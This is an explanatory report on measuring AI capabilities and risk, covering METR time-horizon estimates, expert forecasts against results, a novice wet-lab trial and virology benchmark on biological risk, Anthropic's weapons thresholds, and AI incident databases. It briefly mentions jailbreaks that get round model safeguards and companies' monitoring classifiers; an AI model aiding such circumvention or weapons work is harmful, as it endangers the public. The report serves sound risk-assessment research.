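Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for an 80 per cent success rate is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

If β is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours should succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, its 80 per cent horizon is only 15 minutes. Two models with the same 50 per cent horizon can therefore have 80 per cent horizons that differ fourfold. The success rate that matters depends on the use. An attacker who can try many times may need only 50 per cent or less, while a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised may need 99 per cent. If β is 1, this model's 99 per cent horizon is about two and a half minutes.

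METR estimates the error by resampling. It draws groups of related tasks at random, then tasks within each group, then single attempts, and fits the curve again to every new set. The range that holds 95 per cent of the results becomes the error bar. METR (2026) published these estimates in January, when it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228:

| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks |
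|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

The error bars are widest for the best models because few tasks are long enough to make them fail. Even the new set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them.

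From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 165 days on the old task set and every 131 days on the new one. Since 2024 the figures are 109 and 89 days. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, one of 131 days by about 7, and one of 89 days by about 17. The models and years are nearly the same in both task sets, so much of the apparent acceleration came from changing the measure, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones.

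The best models then became too capable for the tasks to measure them well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already estimated at about 12 hours. The error bar for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end equals the estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, and the upper end is well beyond Cotra's range for December. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but still thought it showed faster progress than expected.

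### How far to trust the scale

Some errors in the horizon have little effect on the trend. In November 2026 the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. If half the people who try an hour-long task fail, the average time of those who succeed makes the task look easier than it is. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

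ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length. METR may have assigned its most skilled people to its hardest tasks. If so, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for other tasks, and the true horizon has grown faster than the published one.

Equal steps on the scale may also not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid growth since 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes,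 and o3 reached two hours less than a year later, so the models in between passed through the easier range. A forecaster who extends that pace would overestimate later progress unless something else sped it up afterwards, as reasoning models may have done.

The tasks may also not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured internally with estimates of METR's horizon for the same models, extrapolated from the models' capability index scores. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because METR did not measure those horizons directly. But the gap is too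 large to ignore, and it is consistent with Epoch's results from trying models on its own staff's work.

In METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work that calls for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

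The likely reason is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so the horizon probably exaggerates progress at work that nobody can check quickly. This matters less for dangers such as breaking into computer systems, where the result is checkable, than for those such as directing a research programme, where it mostly is not.

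### Forecasts against results

Three of LEAP's questions about AI's abilities already have an answer or a partial one.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
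| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The programming result looks like the largest miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score the median expert expected at the end of 2030 about five years early. However, the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points. The median forecast of 14 per cent meant that the best model would solve about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader pointed out that the best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them.

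The institute told panelists that the record time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April, the day the survey opened. At the slowest of METR's trends, a doubling every 196 days, the record would have reached 3.7 hours by the end of December. It would have reached 5.8 hours at the pace since 2023 and about 11 at the pace since 2024. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, both below even the slowest trend. While the survey was still open, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists who answered in the last few days could have known this.

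Panelists in the same wave were also asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80 per cent success, and their answers are stranger. The median expert gave an even chance of this happening by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2028. The slowest trend, starting from 1.5 hours, reaches eight in August 2027. An expert who held both median views, 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight at the end of 2030, would expect the horizon to take more than three years to double, compared with seven months in the past. Some panelists may expect such a slowdown, or doubt that METR could measure eight-hour reliability in time. Others may not have compared their two answers.

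The third forecast gave a probability of 60 per cent by 2040, which is compatible with an early success, but the timing of the proof is still informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025, and the proof came 14 months later. According to Bazir, in a news item on the panel, experts put the chance by 2030 at 20 per cent. If that chance was spread evenly over the period, they allowed about 5 per cent for the first 14 months. A quarter of experts gave a probability above 81 per cent for 2040 and another quarter gave one below 30 per cent, so the result is stronger evidence against some panelists' forecasts than others.

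The experts had also expected a best score of 75 per cent by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6 per cent on the harder fourth tier. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly underestimated AI on every resolved question about its test scores.

Early results exaggerate the pattern, however. A question such as "will AI do this by 2040?" can resolve as yes in any year, but cannot resolve as no until 2040, so forecasts that were too low show up before those that were too high. Forecasts of record scores have the same bias, because a record can pass the forecast early but can never fall. LEAP's forecasts about the spread of AI through the economy will be a fairer test, and could turn out too high. One of them is that 18 per cent of American working hours will use generative AI in 2030, compared with about 4 per cent in late 2024.

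### What one question actually asked

Some of LEAP's results are harder to interpret because of how the institute worded a question or summarised the answers. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The rapid scenario came closest to what leaders of AI companies predict. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of it. Critics who checked the questionnaire in November 2025 found that it had asked panelists what percentage of LEAP's own members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was.

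An expert's forecast of the share of the panel that will call progress rapid can be much higher than the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 10 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15 per cent to call progress rapid even if it does not. Her best estimate of the share is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15, or 22.5 per cent, more than twice her probability of rapid progress. A colleague who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would give nearly the same answer. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards the average of 22.5 per cent, while absolute error would reward the likeliest figure, 15 per cent.

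Few panelists probably did this arithmetic. The question took up three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some answers are probably shares and others probabilities, and nobody can now tell which are which.

The institute corrected the text, which now gives 23 per cent as the share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so a direct question could not be scored, while the panel's vote can be. One of its researchers added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, so the mistake had no large effect on the results. The critics accepted this and noted that they were disputing only one of 18 questions, but it was the one closest to what most readers wanted to know.

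A question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2026 wave avoids the confusion. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defined as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. This is a real probability, though still one about the panel's opinion. The median expert gave 80 per cent and, assuming it happens, 2050 as the date by which it is as likely as not. Reporting 2050 without that assumption makes the forecast look earlier than it is. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

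Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made a related complaint about a summary. In a February 2026 blog post, the institute wrote that superforecasters were the most bullish group on AI's forecasting ability, since their median forecast was that AI would beat the institute's own test, ForecastBench, by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the post left out a caveat from the full report. Several superforecasters expected AI to win early because of the test's design. The test compares many AI systems with a human baseline from 2024, so one of them might pass by luck, and many of its questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where machines have an advantage. The company has a commercial reason to object, but the omission did change the meaning of the forecast,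 because an early date could reflect either confidence in AI or distrust of the test.

### Catastrophe if progress is slow, and if it is rapid

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked directly about disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as one in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Panelists gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities on the assumption that something else happens first. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's probabilities of a catastrophe related to AI:

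| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. Experts also judged that AI would account for about two thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow.

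Unlike the AI Impacts question about long-run outcomes, these forecasts separate the danger of AI from the speed of its progress. If panelists in the next round give the same probabilities within each scenario but think the rapid scenario is more likely, their overall estimate of the risk will have risen because they expect faster progress. Calculating that overall estimate requires a sound probability for each scenario, which the first wave did not provide because its question was misread.

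Speed itself may not account for the whole fivefold gap in risk. A world with rapid progress by 2030 may also be one in which companies are racing and governments have chosen not to interfere, and panelists may be counting the danger of those conditions too. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, which supports a direct effect of speed. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity. Only one scenario can come true, so nobody will be able to check the forecasts for the other.

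The scenarios also leave out part of the range of possible outcomes. A critic of the first wave objected that its slow scenario was already ambitious, with household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. A panelist who expects less progress than that has to answer questions about a world they find improbable. If the wording has not changed much since, the 2 per cent for slow progress may overstate the chance that AI stalls.

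The same wave produced a much higher figure for a far less severe harm, which is easy to confuse with these. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. A catastrophe by LEAP's definition would kill more than 800 million people. If the smaller harm does happen, experts gave even odds that it comes by 2035 and a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by 62 per cent gives an overall chance of about 31 per cent by 2035 and 16 per cent by 2031.

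Panelists thought the most likely causes were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Such events have many causes, so people may disagree about whether AI drove a particular one. The forecast is still valuable because, unlike a forecast about 2100, it concerns a harm that can be recorded in the next few years.

Some of the wave's other questions will be answered sooner. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. Recorded losses depend on how many victims report a crime as well as on how many there are, so a rise would not by itself show how much AI contributed.

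Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the order as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

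## Biological risk: expert estimates, a virology test and a laboratory trial

LEAP's experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI in general, which combines dangers that work in very different ways. For one of these, AI help with making biological weapons, researchers have produced an expert forecast, a benchmark and a laboratory experiment, but the results are hard to reconcile. Experts in the forecast associated a certain test score with a fivefold rise in risk. A model reached that score years earlier than they expected, but novices with access to that model and others did no better at a core set of laboratory tasks than novices without AI.

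### A risk estimate that depended on a test score

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78 per cent of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

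The median expert's baseline was 0.3 per cent a year, or one such epidemic about every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent, or one about every 67 years, if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on laboratory problems. Some of the other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. The institute then checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best of five teams of virologists by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another capability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

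Anyone who held both median views must have thought the score unlikely to come soon. The 1.5 per cent estimate assumed that AI would reach the score by early 2026. If *p* is the probability they gave this, the baseline of 0.3 per cent had to be at least 1.5 per cent × *p*, so *p* was at most 20 per cent. Once the score arrived, they had to raise their estimate to 1.5 per cent to be consistent.

A later survey suggests that people did not react this strongly. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that after August 2025 the institute questioned a second group of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. By then o3 had passed the mark, and the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent. The match may be partly luck,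 since the respondents were different people and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Even so, if estimates of the risk had risen fivefold, the second median should have been at least somewhat higher.

One possible reason is that people who imagine an AI matching the best virologists also imagine it being good at much else. Once a real model reaches that score, they can also see its weaknesses. If so, conditional forecasts overstate how much opinion will change when the condition is met.

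The panel also forecast the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell by about two thirds, to 0.4 per cent, if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and the law required companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders.

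### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, and 172 of them include images. Because its developers left out explicitly hazardous material, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent AI model, treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out an attack.

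The questions are hard even for specialists. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on the test, and 21.1 per cent on the 107 questions without images. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers who ran the laboratory trial notes that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Anthropic's later models scored more than twice the virologists' average. The company changed its testing software during 2026, and two models have scores from both versions:

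| | Older software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

The first two scores come from *Section 2*, a set of notes on an Anthropic document from April 2026. The rest come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September.

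With the new software, Opus 5 went from three points ahead of Mythos 5 to four points behind, so gaps of this size don't show which model knows more virology. Scores have not clearly risen since April. The models still get about two in five questions wrong, so they have not saturated the test in the usual sense. It is unclear whether progress has stalled or some of the questions they miss are faulty.

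The test has still lost its main use for safety. METR explains that companies could once cite models' below-expert scores as evidence that the risk was low. Those scores were reassuring because a model that knows less than a specialist can add little to what the specialist knows. Every model in the table scores far above the virologists' average, which is Anthropic's threshold for a notable score. High scores are harder to interpret because they don't show whether an untrained person could use the knowledge.

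### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) set out to answer that question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

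Participants had five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main comparison in advance.

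| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

In the main comparison, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the other group's.

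The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers chose the trial's size on the assumption that about 19 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not take 40 per cent of novices through the core tasks, but only weak evidence that they did not double novices' small chance of success.

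The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better at cell culture, though the difference just missed significance (P = 0.059), and it succeeded about six days sooner. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding everyone else weakens the protection of random assignment, because access to AI may affect who keeps coming. It was also one of several comparisons. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, since a group that starts more tasks is likely to stay ahead at the later steps, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be.

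After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. A survey of only the internet group would have shown growing confidence in AI among people who had not used it in the laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

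### The forecasts and the result

Before the results were known, the institute asked the second group of 77 forecasters to predict the share of novices who would complete the core tasks. These were the median answers:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

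Forecasters had underestimated AI on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, in LEAP and in the institute's own study of biological risk, but this time they overestimated it. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

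Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, having seen the result and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This fall is small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters, although their answers were less scattered than before.

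They also estimated the outbreak risk given different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 per cent if a quarter did and 1.3 per cent if half did. These points lie close to a straight line, and extending it back to a trial in which no novice succeeded gives a risk of about 0.19 per cent. On this reading, almost two thirds of the 0.3 per cent comes from sources other than AI-assisted novices. That is plausible, because the question covered accidents as well as deliberate releases, and skilled people can cause both. This baseline risk also explains why a tenfold increase in novices' success would raise the estimated risk only about fourfold.

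### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Much of the argument about the trial concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in the laboratory and can hardly learn from text. If a lack of this skill stopped the novices, better chatbots will not help much, but newer models might help if the problem was bad advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and chat records from the DNA assembly task. The first step, choosing the right materials from a list, needs no manual skill. According to the notebooks, 33 people in the AI group used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 who requested materials as having requested the correct ones, but many had requested wrong items along with the right ones. Because only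 12 completed the task, the higher count had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41 per cent (12 out of 29), compared with the 21 per cent (12 out of 56) implied by the original count. If better advice had led all 60 people to start the hands-on stage with the right plan, and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Even if better advice had doubled the rate of success on all three together, a trial of this size would probably not have detected the difference.

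Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and cope better with badly written questions. The trial began with o3, Claude Opus 4 and other models of that period. GPT-5 became available to participants only for the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The trial is therefore a weak guide to late-2026 models on anything that depended on the quality of the advice. Its results on what beginners can manage without AI should go out of date more slowly.

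The forecasters expected little change, however. After learning the result, their median prediction for the AI group was 7 per cent if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent if they did so in 2030. They may be right, but they had just been surprised by a result that favoured cautious forecasts.

Few novices finished the core tasks, but more than half of those without AI managed the cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience as a defence.

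### Knowledge, skill and intent

The three measures disagree partly because they cover different steps between an AI model and an epidemic. The virology test measures knowledge through questions that experts wrote in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The trial measures whether beginners can use that knowledge to succeed at hands-on work. The forecast covers every step up to the deaths, including whether anyone tries to cause an epidemic.

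The trial also covers less of the laboratory work than the headline suggests. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to carry out the whole process. This made the work easier than it would be in reality, but participants also had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help or study at home, which made it harder. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined person with a year to spend might learn to use the tools better, and METR adds that software others build on top of a model may make it more useful months after its release.

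Benchmarks and trials cannot measure intent, and the little evidence about it comes from the companies' own monitoring. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that the company acted voluntarily. The number of would-be attackers could be lower, because research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, or higher, because one company can monitor only its own users and may miss some of them.

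These people were scientists, and the trial tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about them. Whether AI helps a team of experts develop something new is a separate question. METR says it is harder to study because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and dangerous research needs closer oversight.

### How Anthropic applies its thresholds

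Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

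For the lower threshold, CB-1, the company says it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed it, and treats its strongest models as if they had, without trying to choose between the benchmark and the trial. It then applies the matching safeguards, including classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen and controls against theft of the model. The evidence it cites for Mythos 5.1 includes the virology score and two longer tests of planning, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a mark of 0.80. Acting on a test score that may exaggerate the danger is justified because the inconvenience to legitimate biologists is small compared with the great many lives that could be lost if a model were underestimated.

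Judging the higher threshold depends heavily on human opinion. Anthropic asks outside experts to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The ratings vary a good deal. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

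In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in AI models for up to 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This result comes close to meeting the CB-2 definition, which describes a model that makes up for missing specialists. Anthropic concluded that the specialists were still modestly better at spotting technical details, and that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold because of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. The exercise had only five teams and a defensive task, so it could not have settled whether the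 model met the threshold.

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without AI. Anthropic also found that the model still overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

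Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross the higher threshold, but he objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed it. The estimate of time saved nearly doubled between the two models, and no published rule connects that figure to the decision. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and that their abilities will then jump. He is not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance.

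A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a project needs four independent abilities, and a model provides three of them with a probability of 0.9 each and the fourth, sound judgement, with a probability of 0.05. The project then succeeds about 4 per cent of the time. A new technique that raises the fourth probability to 0.6 raises success to 44 per cent without changing scores on the other three. Anthropic looks for weak judgement, so its testers would probably notice if a new model had overcome it, but they would be less likely to notice if users discovered the technique after release.

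Larger and more frequent trials would help, but four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks companies use in between still indicate what they appear to. It also proposes having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

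Anthropic already does some of this. It restricted access to advanced biology functions in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it judged that neither had crossed the higher threshold. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If a later trial showed a large effect, the company could tighten these controls within days. A developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them, so for such models the evidence would be needed before release.

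## Counts of AI incidents

The virology test and the laboratory trial measured what AI could help people do, whereas incident databases record what has already gone wrong or nearly has. The best-known counts have risen steeply, but this does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the counts also depend on how much journalists write and how many people use AI. Other data are needed to separate these effects.

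### How the two main databases work

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors check it and merge all reports of the same event into one entry. The database covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system may have played a part. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in about May 2026, based on 5,866 submissions.

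The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically collects news in many languages. A commercial news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models then classify each event as an incident (harm occurred), a hazard (harm could plausibly follow) or neither. Around May 2026, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a later article can create a second entry for the same event.

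The automated method finds far more events, but it is less selective. In early October 2026 the OECD monitor listed the same deepfake video of an Indian actress on two consecutive days, and three entries on one day described overlapping attacks on South Korean financial firms. It labelled a North Korean missile test an incident because the missile reportedly used AI for guidance. At the end of October it also counted students cheating in exams with AI glasses.

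Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tried to merge these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They removed duplicates and discarded OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents months earlier. Overlap with the other databases explains part of the gap between those two figures, but the screening shows that the monitor's raw total is not a count of separate harms.

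### The recorded trend

The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The report also says the OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

Later figures are higher still. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 entries that the AI Incident Database added between August and October 2025. The table extends the series using Atherton's later roundups and the entry numbers on the database's home page in mid-November 2026.

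| Period | New entries | Entries per month |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

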